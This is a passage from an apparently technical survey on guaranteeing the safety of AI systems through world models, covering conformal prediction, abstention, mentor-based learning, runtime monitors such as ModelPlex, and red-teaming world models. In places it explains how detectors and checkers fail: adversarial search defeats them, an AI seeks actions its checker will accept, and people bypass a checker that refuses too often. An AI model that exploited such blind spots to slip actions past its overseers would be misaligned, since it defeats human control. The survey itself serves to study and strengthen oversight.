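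Other measures of distance allow for many small changes in the scores as well as a few large ones, which can give narrower sets. Rahaman and colleagues use one of them for a robot moving among other agents, whose behaviour depends on observable conditions such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial trajectories for the current density, calibrate on those, and widen the sets to allow for differences between artificial and real behaviour. In simulation, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on the original data. However, the guarantee depends on a limit on the generative model's error. Since that model also predicts how an environment will behave, this limit is another model gap that someone has to measure or assume.

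Using the sets can itself cause the shift. If a robot keeps farther from obstacles because its calibrated safety margin has grown, it follows different paths and makes different errors from those in the calibration data. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that such margins can't, in general, be calibrated just once before deployment. Their robots instead run a batch of missions, calculate new margins from the errors, and repeat. Before each change, the method calculates the most that the change could raise any mission's score and adds that amount to the threshold, so that the guarantee still holds after the change.

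This works when engineers can derive such a limit from the equations of the robots' motion and control software. For an AI that acts in an economy, nobody has equations that give a limit on how much a new safeguard could change people's behaviour. The method also requires a new batch of real missions after every change.

When conditions drift gradually, the user can choose weights for the calibration cases in advance, for instance by giving recent cases more weight. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani analysed this version of conformal prediction in 2023. Their bound lowers the guaranteed coverage by a penalty, to which each calibration case adds in proportion to its weight and to how far conditions have moved since it was recorded. Suppose there is one independent outcome per day, and the distribution moves by at most 0.1 percentage points of total variation per day. With equal weights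 on the last 99 days, the penalty is at most 9.9 percentage points. Using only the last 19 days reduces this maximum to 1.9 points, but 19 outcomes can't support a miss rate below 5%.

The premise here is that conditions drift no faster than some limit. For a machine that wears out slowly, records from similar machines might justify such a limit. But releasing a new AI system can change conditions overnight, and older data don't show by how much.

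All these corrections protect only average coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* that matching the overall distribution of the scores can still leave the sets unreliable for particular inputs. Their method learns to translate new cases into the old conditions, builds sets there, and translates the sets back. It improved coverage for individual inputs on nine datasets, including traffic and epidemic data. But the guarantee for each input holds only if the translation is exact and the sets already had the right coverage for each input under the old conditions.

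### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 to drop all assumptions about the shift and correct the sets after each outcome instead. Their method keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which it uses in place of α to build the set at time *t*, and updates it by the rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens later sets, and each hit raises it by 0.1 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate levels off only when about one outcome in ten is a miss.

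This works for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. With these settings, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 outcomes, and within 0.1 points after 100,000. But this share is an average over time, so the misses may all occur right after conditions change, when the robot most needs accurate sets. Rahaman and colleagues reject the method for safe planning because such an average doesn't ensure safety at any particular moment.

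The larger problem for a safety world model is that the rule needs an outcome after every prediction, so it can be used only where people are already building up a track record. For a catastrophe, the first miss is the event the checker should have prevented, and widening later prediction sets doesn't undo it.

The rule is useful for routine predictions with quick feedback. A world model that predicts thousands of customer replies a day could keep its prediction sets calibrated while customers' habits change. But the adjusted sets would provide no information about its predictions for actions that nobody allows.

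### Untried actions and changed mechanisms

In the earlier example, a valve may fail above the pressures operators have used. The calibration data are the same whether the valve is weak or sound, so a conformal method returns the same prediction set for raising the pressure in both cases. A set that leaves out failure is wrong if the valve is weak, and a set that includes it makes the checker block the action even if the valve is sound. Better weights on the calibration data can't change this. Some robot controllers use a conformal threshold to refuse unfamiliar inputs. Doing the same here would avoid a false guarantee but leave the valve's behaviour unknown.

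Engineers can extend the guarantee to a new pressure only by adding an assumption. They may know from physics that the stress on the valve grows smoothly with pressure, so errors at slightly higher pressures can't suddenly become much larger. The guarantee is then only as good as the physical argument that no other mechanism takes over at the new pressure.

If the mechanism changes, the sets can be wrong even for familiar actions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars. The road, the positions of the cars and the planned manoeuvre may look exactly as they did during calibration, while the other driver now reacts differently. A classifier that compares old and new inputs finds no difference, so every weight is 1 and the sets stay the same.

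In principle, the weighting theorem also covers this case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for any shift, including one in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as long as the joint likelihood ratio of inputs and outcomes is known and finite. They think the ratio can be estimated mainly when only the inputs change, or when outcomes become more or less frequent but each kind of outcome still occurs under the same circumstances as before. For other changes, estimating the ratio requires outcomes from the new conditions. Engineers could collect those for ordinary driving by grading a random sample of trips each week, and they would probably notice the change in the other drivers fairly soon. If nobody has tried an action, though, they would have no outcomes to grade before the one the set was supposed to predict.

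## Abstaining outside the validated domain

When nobody has outcome data for a kind of action, a checker can still refuse to rely on the world model for it. This is called abstention, and it means that the system declines to predict or act and hands over to a fallback. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones was badly wrong about Hurricane Lee, with no sign of the error. If a separate check had flagged the storm as unlike the training data, forecasters could have turned to another model.

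An abstaining system has four parts. The first is a description of the validated domain, which can be a written list of conditions, such as the declared operating envelope of a self-driving car, or a store of past cases. The second is a detector that scores how far a new case lies outside that domain. Some detectors are monitors that engineers derive from a safety proof. The third is a threshold that turns the score into a decision to accept or refuse the case. The fourth is a fallback that takes over after a refusal, perhaps by stopping, switching to a simpler controller or calling a person.

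### Trading errors against refusals

Selective prediction, meaning prediction with the option to abstain, goes back to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, according to Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. Suppose people have graded a world model's predictions for 1,000 actions. The model was highly confident about 600 of them and wrong on 6, moderately confident about 300 and wrong on 30, and unsure about 100 and wrong on 40. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate but accepts fewer cases:

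| Rule | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |
| Refuse when unsure | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Accept only when highly confident | 600 | 6 | 1% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits the curve that plots this trade-off to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). An overseer can fix the error rate and accept as many cases as possible, or fix the acceptance rate and make as few errors as possible. (The field calls the acceptance rate "coverage", which is not the same thing as the coverage of a prediction set.)

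Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses graded cases to choose which inputs to refuse, so that the error rate among accepted cases stays below a target with a chosen level of confidence. This guarantee is more useful to a checker than the conformal guarantee, which limits harmful approvals only as a share of all proposals. But the 3/N rule still applies to the accepted cases, so showing a very low error rate takes just as much data.

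The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the graded ones. A threshold on the model's own confidence can't catch errors that its confidence doesn't reveal, so the detector has to test whether the case is unfamiliar.

### Why unfamiliar cases are hard to recognise

A novelty detector has to learn from familiar cases alone, since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything else. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if some method's error approaches the best achievable error as familiar data accumulate, for every combination of familiar and novel cases in a stated range. The paper proves that no method can do this if the range is unrestricted. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel cases. If a sound valve and a corroded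 one can give the same reading, a detector that uses only the reading can't tell them apart.

Removing the overlap isn't enough. An input missing from the detector's training data may be novel, or it may be of a familiar kind that hasn't come up yet. If only finitely many inputs are possible, enough data will eventually include nearly all the familiar ones. Otherwise the data will always have gaps, and we can't tell from the data which gaps are harmless. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Narrower problems are easier, such as recognising images whose content and style clearly differ from the training images. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should design different detectors for different situations instead of expecting a universal one.

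*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" standard of learnability. Such standards usually let the amount of data required depend on the unknown truth. If this one does, a good detector exists after enough data, but an overseer may be unable to tell when there is enough, as with the unknown N in the first Bayesian theorem.

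Detectors often work well on the shifts that researchers test. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for reinforcement learning agents that uses only two statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors on standard tests, averaging about five percentage points higher accuracy with about a 600th of the computation. However, it cannot detect a change that leaves both statistics the same. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) found that a novelty detector helped a planner cope with an imperfect world model in simulated robot manipulation, which is reassuring for that kind of task.

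Detectors do much worse when someone searches for inputs they will miss. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the proposed adversarial-image detectors they examined, as Goldwasser and colleagues recount. An AI that searches for actions its checker will accept tests a detector in a similar way, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

A detector may also lack the information it needs. Many world models compress observations into an internal state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something that matters for safety. If the compression drops that difference, a detector that reads only the internal state will classify the case as familiar.

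### Predicting only where the data settle the answer

Some methods guarantee few errors without a general novelty detector by restricting which rules could be true. Suppose a valve holds up to some limit and fails at any higher pressure, and the limit is a whole number from 1 to 10 bar. The valve has held at 5 bar and failed at 8, so the limit is 5, 6 or 7. It holds at 4 bar and fails at 9 under all three limits, but whether it holds at 6 or 7 depends on which limit is correct. A learner that predicts only where all three limits give the same answer can't be wrong, provided the true limit is a whole number from 1 to 10. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that this is the largest region in which a learner can be certain of the answer.

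"Knows what it knows" learning (Li and colleagues, 2008) holds learners that see cases one at a time to this standard. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a learner that must never make a wrong prediction and tries to abstain as rarely as possible. After abstaining, it sees the right answer. In the valve example, each abstention rules out at least one of the ten possible limits, so the learner can abstain at most nine times. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) combines several such learners to learn both how an environment changes and what rewards it gives. The combination amounts to a small world model that can abstain.

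If the limit can be any number, the abstentions may never end, because each answer leaves a smaller gap that the next case can fall into. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in such a setting. The learner also needs someone to supply the right answers. If the valve has held at 5 bar and never failed, the learner abstains at every pressure from 6 to 10 bar until someone tests the valve at one of them.

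### Guarantees for arbitrary new inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the endless abstentions by letting the learner see a batch of new inputs before it decides which to refuse. It needs *n* training examples with known answers and *n* new inputs without answers, which an adversary may choose with full knowledge of the method and the training data. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

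1. Fit a rule to the training examples.
2. Look for a rival rule that gives the same answers on the training examples but different answers on many of the new inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two rules differ.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no rival differs on more than a small share of the new inputs still accepted.

The true rule fits the training data perfectly, so it is a possible rival. If the fitted rule were still wrong on more than that small share, the search would have continued. The algorithm rarely refuses familiar inputs because it never refuses a training example.

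The method covers any class of yes-or-no rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every pattern of answers. For a VC dimension of 10 and an *n* of about 4.6 million, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the algorithm accepts and wrongly answers at most 1% of the new inputs, and that it refuses at most 1% of ordinary inputs. Lowering both figures to 0.1% takes about 600 million examples. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, reducing both figures by the same factor requires increasing the data by roughly the square of that factor. An overseer who tolerates more refusals needs less data.

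Rejectron can refuse a far larger share of shifted inputs than of ordinary ones. The share of shifted inputs it refuses is at most the share of ordinary inputs it refuses plus the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. The strong shift in the robot-arm experiment had a distance of 63.7%, so Rejectron could refuse about 64% of such cases and still satisfy the bound. If it did, and 1% of all cases were accepted and wrong, nearly 3% of the accepted cases would be wrong.

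The guarantee assumes that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed, so it wouldn't cover drivers who have become more aggressive. It also weakens quickly if no rule in the class is exactly right. When the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below about 10%, the square root of 1% (up to a constant factor). The guarantee also requires having the inputs in advance, which is difficult for anything beyond an AI's first action.

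Searching for rivals can also take too much computing time. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made some cases practical by requiring less of the learner. Their learner accepts or refuses the whole batch of new inputs. If it accepts, its error on them is small with high probability, whatever their distribution. It must usually accept when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, but it may refuse after even a slight shift.

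One of their methods compares the average of each feature in the old and new inputs, then the averages of products of two features, three features and so on. If these match closely, any simple polynomial has about the same average squared error on both sets. The method therefore works for rules that polynomials can closely bound from above and below, including linear rules, combinations of a few linear rules, and small decision trees. The training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve or random bits. For other classes, including convex sets, Klivans and colleagues proved that every learner of this kind needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

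*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from yes-or-no answers to numerical predictions, which most world models make. The method covers networks with a fixed number of layers whose outputs can't change too abruptly. It is fast for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type if the training inputs are bounded and well behaved, but for deeper networks the running time can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The guarantee applies to the predictor that the algorithm trains, so engineers can't simply attach it to an existing world model.

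Two of its premises concern outcomes that nobody has observed. There must be one network that fits both the old and the new conditions reasonably well, and the new outcomes must not be too extreme. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that some limit on extreme outcomes is necessary. Inputs alone can't confirm either premise, and a catastrophe might violate both.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, studied inputs that arrive one at a time. An adversary inserts arbitrary inputs into an ordinary stream, and the learner may refuse those without penalty. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over a million inputs, with a VC dimension of 10, it makes at most about 480 mistakes and on average refuses at most two ordinary inputs. They also proved that if the learner doesn't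 know the distribution and the adversary fixes the insertions in advance, then for some hypothesis classes a tenfold cut in mistakes requires about ten times as many needless refusals. Keeping mistakes to a small fixed number can then mean refusing a constant share of ordinary inputs, however long the stream runs. Either result would be excellent for a spam filter, but 480 mistakes is far too many for actions that can cause a catastrophe.

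### Asking a mentor

A system in an unfamiliar situation can ask someone who knows what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses a Bayesian agent that does this. The agent adds world models to a set, most probable first, until they cover a share β of the total weight, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across that set. It lets a mentor choose the action when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

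They proved that such an agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any given kind of event, even one that its designers can't describe. The proof uses a copy of the true model in which all reward stops once the event happens. Until the event happens, this copy keeps a constant share *c* of the true model's weight, like the earlier copy with an added disaster clause. As long as the agent takes the copy into account, causing the event looks worthless to it. If the true model's prior weight is *w*, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*).

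This caution doesn't block everything new, because once the mentor has caused a harmless event, the agent has a precedent for it. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its requests for help become vanishingly rare. But the theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens, and the required caution is extreme. If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires the agent to consider all but one part in two billion of the total weight. Exact calculation is infeasible except for very simple sets of models. The true world must also be among the candidates.

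*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the Bayesian calculation. Its agent never observes how risky an action was and learns only from what the mentor does. The paper first proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into so many sections, each with its own safe action, that the agent can't ask about most of them.

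Avoiding this requires two further premises. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and lessons must carry over between similar situations, in the sense that copying the mentor's action from another situation adds at most *L* times the distance between the two situations to the risk. The agent then takes the action its learned policy picks if it has seen the mentor choose that action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some mistakes are permanent.

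Convergence is very slow when situations have many features. With *n* features and T steps, the 2025 bounds on extra risk and on the share of steps with a request both contain the factor T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). For one feature and a million steps, this factor is about 3%. For ten features it is 53%, and reducing it to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. The result therefore supports asking when unsure, but it doesn't usefully bound the risk over any realistic number of steps.

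The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect novelty detector. Their example is a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and one of 3.1 millimetres. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, the distance measure must treat the two as far apart. The weak valve has the same problem, because only someone who already suspected the jump in risk would know to treat the pressures on either side of it as far apart.

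All these bounds compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. Even a small risk from the mentor at each step adds up over a long run. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, and should demonstrate actions instead of approving them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have come up with. This is an obstacle to using mentors for AI systems whose plans are beyond human experts.

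### What happens after a refusal

Some systems can stop with little loss. Blanchard and colleagues take their main example from computer processors, which save time by predicting which branch a program will take next. If the processor abstains, it waits until the correct branch is known. An AI that buys office supplies can usually wait for a person too. A car in fast traffic, a ventilator or a half-finished operation can't safely stop at an arbitrary moment, so each needs a fallback that keeps working, such as a surgeon who is ready to take over.

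Whether a stricter threshold makes a system safer depends on how often the fallback fails. Take the 1,000 graded actions again, and suppose that a failed fallback does as much harm as a wrong prediction:

| Rule | Failures if the fallback fails 5% of the time | Failures if it fails 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 76 | 76 |
| Refuse when unsure | 41 | 56 |
| Accept only when highly confident | 26 | 86 |

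The strictest rule is the safest with the better fallback, but with the worse one it causes more harm than never refusing, because it sends the fallback 300 cases in which the model would have failed only 10% of the time. The fallback's failure rate is difficult to estimate because it takes over mainly in unusual conditions, while most of its record may come from ordinary ones.

A refusal can also come too late. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and by the time the robot reacts it may be unable to stop. A detector that flags the obstacle only at that point gives a correct warning too late for it to be useful. The checker therefore has to ensure before each action that a safe fallback is available, which requires predicting the fallback's outcome as well.

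People come under pressure to bypass a system that refuses often. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the system refuses 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it refuses 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its refusals are false alarms. Reviewers may start approving refused actions without reading them, and managers may loosen the threshold to get work done. The proofs assume that the system doesn't carry out a refused action. If reviewers approve half of the refused actions at random, about 50 of the 100 dangerous actions go ahead instead of one.

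## Models that bound outcomes, with run-time checks

A checker can avoid some refusals by using a world model that bounds outcomes instead of predicting them. For example, the model can return a set of possibilities wide enough to contain whatever a driver does. Such a set is called an over-approximation because it contains everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that can't. A model that returns over-approximations is nondeterministic, meaning it allows several outcomes without giving any of them a probability. Conformal prediction sets are different because they leave out a chosen share of outcomes.

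To check a plan, a verifier starts with every state the system might be in now, then collects the set of states the model allows after one step, after two, and so on. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model a sound abstraction if the real next state is always one that the model allows. With such a model, the real system always stays within the collected sets, so if none of them contains a harmful state, the real system never reaches one.

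As Ammann argued, a model that bounds outcomes can be very vague as long as it leaves out no possible outcome. This still needs evidence, but a limit can be easier to support than a prediction. For example, tyre grip limits how hard the driver ahead can brake, even though nobody knows when they will.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived a following distance from such limits. In their model, the car ahead may brake at any moment and at any rate up to B, but it may not reverse. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, where *b* is less than B.

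In the worst case, the front car brakes at B immediately, while the rear car accelerates until it responds. If the front car's speed is *v*, it travels *v*²/2B before it stops. If the rear car's speed is *u*, it travels *u*ρ + ½*a*ρ² while responding, reaches a speed of *u* + *a*ρ, and then needs another (*u* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* to stop. The safe distance is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative:

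d = *u*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*u* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*²/2B

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car loses speed faster. After the two speeds match, the rear car is faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the rear car responds in half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². It then needs 111 metres to stop. The required distance depends on how hard the model lets the front car brake. The last column assumes cars 5 metres long:

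| Hardest braking allowed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 36 m | 2,600 |
| 8 m/s² | 55 m | 1,800 |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m | 1,500 |
| No limit | 111 m | 930 |

Without a limit, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this doesn't allow traffic to flow normally.

They prove that a car that responds this way whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car ahead, whatever the other driver does within the limit. Unlike a simulator checked against only one driving policy, the bounding model also covers a new policy whose odd manoeuvres confuse the drivers ahead, provided those drivers brake no harder than B and don't reverse.

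If the limit is wrong, the guarantee fails. Suppose the rear car stays 55 metres behind, which is right for a limit of 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². Even if the rear car holds its speed for the half second instead of accelerating, it hits the front car at about 7 m/s. The rear car can't detect how hard the front car is able to brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the limit. That would settle what a careful driver may assume, but some cars could still brake harder than the limit.

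### Checking the premise while the system runs

A monitor can test the premise by checking whether each observation falls within the set the model allows, and trigger a fallback if it doesn't. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors from the safety proof itself. A theorem prover produces a few inequalities that test whether the model could have got from the last measured state to the current one, and proves that the model allows the step whenever they hold. A computer can check these inequalities quickly during operation. When they hold, the safety proof applies to what the real system has just done. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the same logic to derive controllers that inherit the safety proof of the following-distance rules.

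The running example in *ModelPlex* is a water tank. Suppose the tank must never contain more than 100 litres, and its controller sets the inflow once a second. The proof requires the controller never to choose an inflow that would exceed the maximum within that second. At 99.4 litres, it may choose at most 0.6 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each decision before it reaches the valve. If the controller asks for 0.9 litres per second, a safe action replaces the request before any water flows.
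- The model monitor compares each new measurement with what the model allows. If the controller chose 0.5 and the tank now contains 100.1 litres instead of 99.9, something is wrong with the valve or the model, and the fallback takes over. But the tank is already too full.
- The prediction monitor checks before each action that the tank would stay within its limit even if the flow differed from the command by some stated amount. With a tolerance of 0.2 litres per second, it allows at most 0.4 at this level, which would have prevented the overflow. It can't prevent one if the valve lets in 0.3 too much.

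The first monitor protects against a bad controller, no matter which AI system makes the decisions. Protecting against a bad model requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible without one.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extended the monitors to allow for inaccurate sensors and for commands that have slightly the wrong effect, as when a wheel slips. They also proved that the fallback can correct an unsafe decision by replacing it before it takes effect. If the physical world violates the model, they proved only that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at the last state that passed the check. The sensors reveal the violation after that moment has passed. In the braking example, a monitor could detect that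 the front car was braking at 10 m/s², but the rear car would have to start braking within about a third of a second to avoid the crash.

Still, a monitor builds a useful record, because it tests the limit every time a car ahead brakes, even when no accident is near. After 300,000 such events without a violation, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that at most one in 100,000 braking events on the same roads exceeds the limit. People can collect this track record for the premise much faster than a record of fatal accidents, but it doesn't carry over to new roads or to drivers who have changed their habits.

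Monitors also need reliable measurements. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround AI components with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. But they acknowledge that these guards often depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. For example, a guard that enforces a following distance cannot respond to a car that the camera fails to recognise.

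### Verifying a controller against a learned camera model

No equation describes what a camera will see on a road, so some researchers train a world model to generate the image for each physical state. A verifier then passes a set of states through the world model, the controller's neural network and the equations of motion, over-approximating the result at each stage. This method, called reachability analysis, produces sets that contain every state the modelled system can reach.

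Earlier image models took random numbers as an extra input to make their images more varied. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes this input, because nobody can say which range of random numbers corresponds to real conditions, and a wide range makes the computed sets of possible outcomes much larger. Geng, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks with 96-by-96-pixel images, looking 20 steps ahead. With a time limit of 7 to 13 minutes per task, the latest version left 1% of the starting region undecided for a car climbing a hill and 4% for a pendulum. On two tasks with four variables, it left 8% undecided for a pole balanced on a cart and 56% for a braking car.

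The first version of the paper also tried to extend the certificates from the image model to the actual camera images, which were simulated too. It widened the final set by a 95% conformal bound on the difference between the two systems' paths. The share of successful starting cells it could certify barely changed for the hill-climbing car but fell from 93% to 65% for the pendulum and from 85% to 13% for the pole, where small errors grow quickly. The later version leaves this step to future work, so its certificates hold only for the modelled system.

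Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that must stop before an obstacle. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells, and followed each for almost 12 seconds at 20 decisions per second. With an existing model of grayscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. In nearly a third of the starting states, the benchmark's car can't stop in time even with full braking, so most of these failures would occur with any controller. The work took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a system with two variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

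For colour images, they trained their own world model. Its inputs are the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a definite set of conditions. After 550 hours, they had settled more than 80% of the cells and had not yet analysed most of the rest. To keep the analysis manageable, they estimated distances with a simple network whose average error was 0.38 metres. A larger network, of the size and type used in the original benchmark, had an error of 0.17 metres but was much harder to verify.

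All these sets over-approximate the learned model's outputs, but safety requires a set that contains everything that can happen in the world. If the model never generates the glare that hides an obstacle, more computing time won't add it to the set. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. Its images matched simulated images it hadn't seen in training better than the earlier image model's did, but this is only reassurance about the gap between the model and the world.

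### People, markets and institutions

No law limits what people will do in the way that physics limits how hard a car can brake. Even for cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guarantee only that the car won't cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other road users. They don't try to rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop them from hitting it, and a rule against ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

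The problem is worse for an AI that writes emails. If its world model allows every reaction a reader could have, some of those reactions are violent, so the checker can't approve any email. Likewise, if a model allows every possible bank run, the checker would block any announcement by a central bank. To narrow the set of possible outcomes, someone has to claim, for example, that nobody will turn violent over a meeting request. That claim rests on how people have behaved so far, which is weak evidence about very rare reactions or situations that AI has changed.

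Dalrymple and colleagues reply that strong models of engineered parts can be combined with loose models of people, with the verifier required to show that the specification holds for every behaviour the loose models allow. This works well when an engineered part limits the harm that people's behaviour can cause. For example, a trading program that has $1,000, can't borrow and can only buy shares outright can't lose more than $1,000, whatever the market does. The model of the market can be extremely loose, because the proof relies on the software that controls the account.

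A medicine pump that can't release more than a safe daily dose protects a patient from any order that a nurse or an AI might enter. But if the patient can save up doses, a model that allows for any patient behaviour includes an overdose, and the pump's limit is no longer enough. Persuasion and bad advice cause harm through people's own decisions, and there may be no engineered part that could limit it. The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI allows for such cases, since it requires the world model to over-approximate an AI's effects only "if feasible". Where that isn't feasible, the overseer has to assume that people will stay within some narrower range of behaviour, and a monitor can report a departure from that range only after it happens.

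## Red-teaming a world model for blind spots

Red-teaming looks for mistakes before deployment by having people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. In a world model, they look for blind spots, where a prediction is both wrong and confident. Suppose an action is certain to cause harm, and a checker blocks any action whose predicted chance of harm is above 1%. If the model wrongly predicts a 50% chance, the checker still blocks the action, but if it predicts 0.1%, the checker lets the action through.

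The red team therefore needs a way to search for such cases and a way to recognise an error when no real outcome is available.

### Ways to search

Experts can design tests around the ways they know these models fail. Co, Hu and colleagues (*WorldSimProbe*, 2026) studied models that predict a video of a robot arm from the commands sent to it. They had noticed that the predicted videos often showed contact that the commands didn't support, so they built scenes likely to cause this error. For instance, they placed an object close to the arm's path, or kept an approach that looks like a grasp but removed the command that would complete it.

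Expert scenarios cover only failures that someone has thought of, whereas gradient search needs only a target, such as a high predicted wind speed. For most neural networks, a program can calculate how a small change to each input would affect the target. The program then changes all the inputs slightly in the most effective direction and repeats both steps hundreds of times.

Dann and colleagues' adversary uses reinforcement learning to search through sequences of actions, guided by the model's real errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, used a signal that is easier to obtain than real error. Their planner simulates many action sequences and carries out the one with the strongest warning signs, such as repeated predictions that differ widely. This is a good way to find gaps in the training data, but a blind spot gives no warning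 signs, so this search may miss it.

Rare-event sampling also estimates how often an event happens. It runs many simulations and, at intervals, duplicates those heading towards the event and drops others, tracking how much probability each remaining run represents. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) used a fast AI weather model to predict which runs of a slower physics-based climate model were heading for a heatwave. With 400 runs, this method matched the heatwave frequencies from 50,000 ordinary runs, even for the rarest events. The AI model alone got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade, but it was good enough to guide the search because the final estimates came from the physics-based model.

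### Hurricane Fiona on Sandy's track

In 2012, Hurricane Sandy made a westward turn unique in the records and hit the East Coast of the United States. Hurricane Fiona took a more usual route in 2022, north to Nova Scotia. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, asked whether slightly different weather two days earlier could have sent Fiona to Sandy's landfall instead. (A gray swan is an extreme event that is plausible but hasn't happened yet.)

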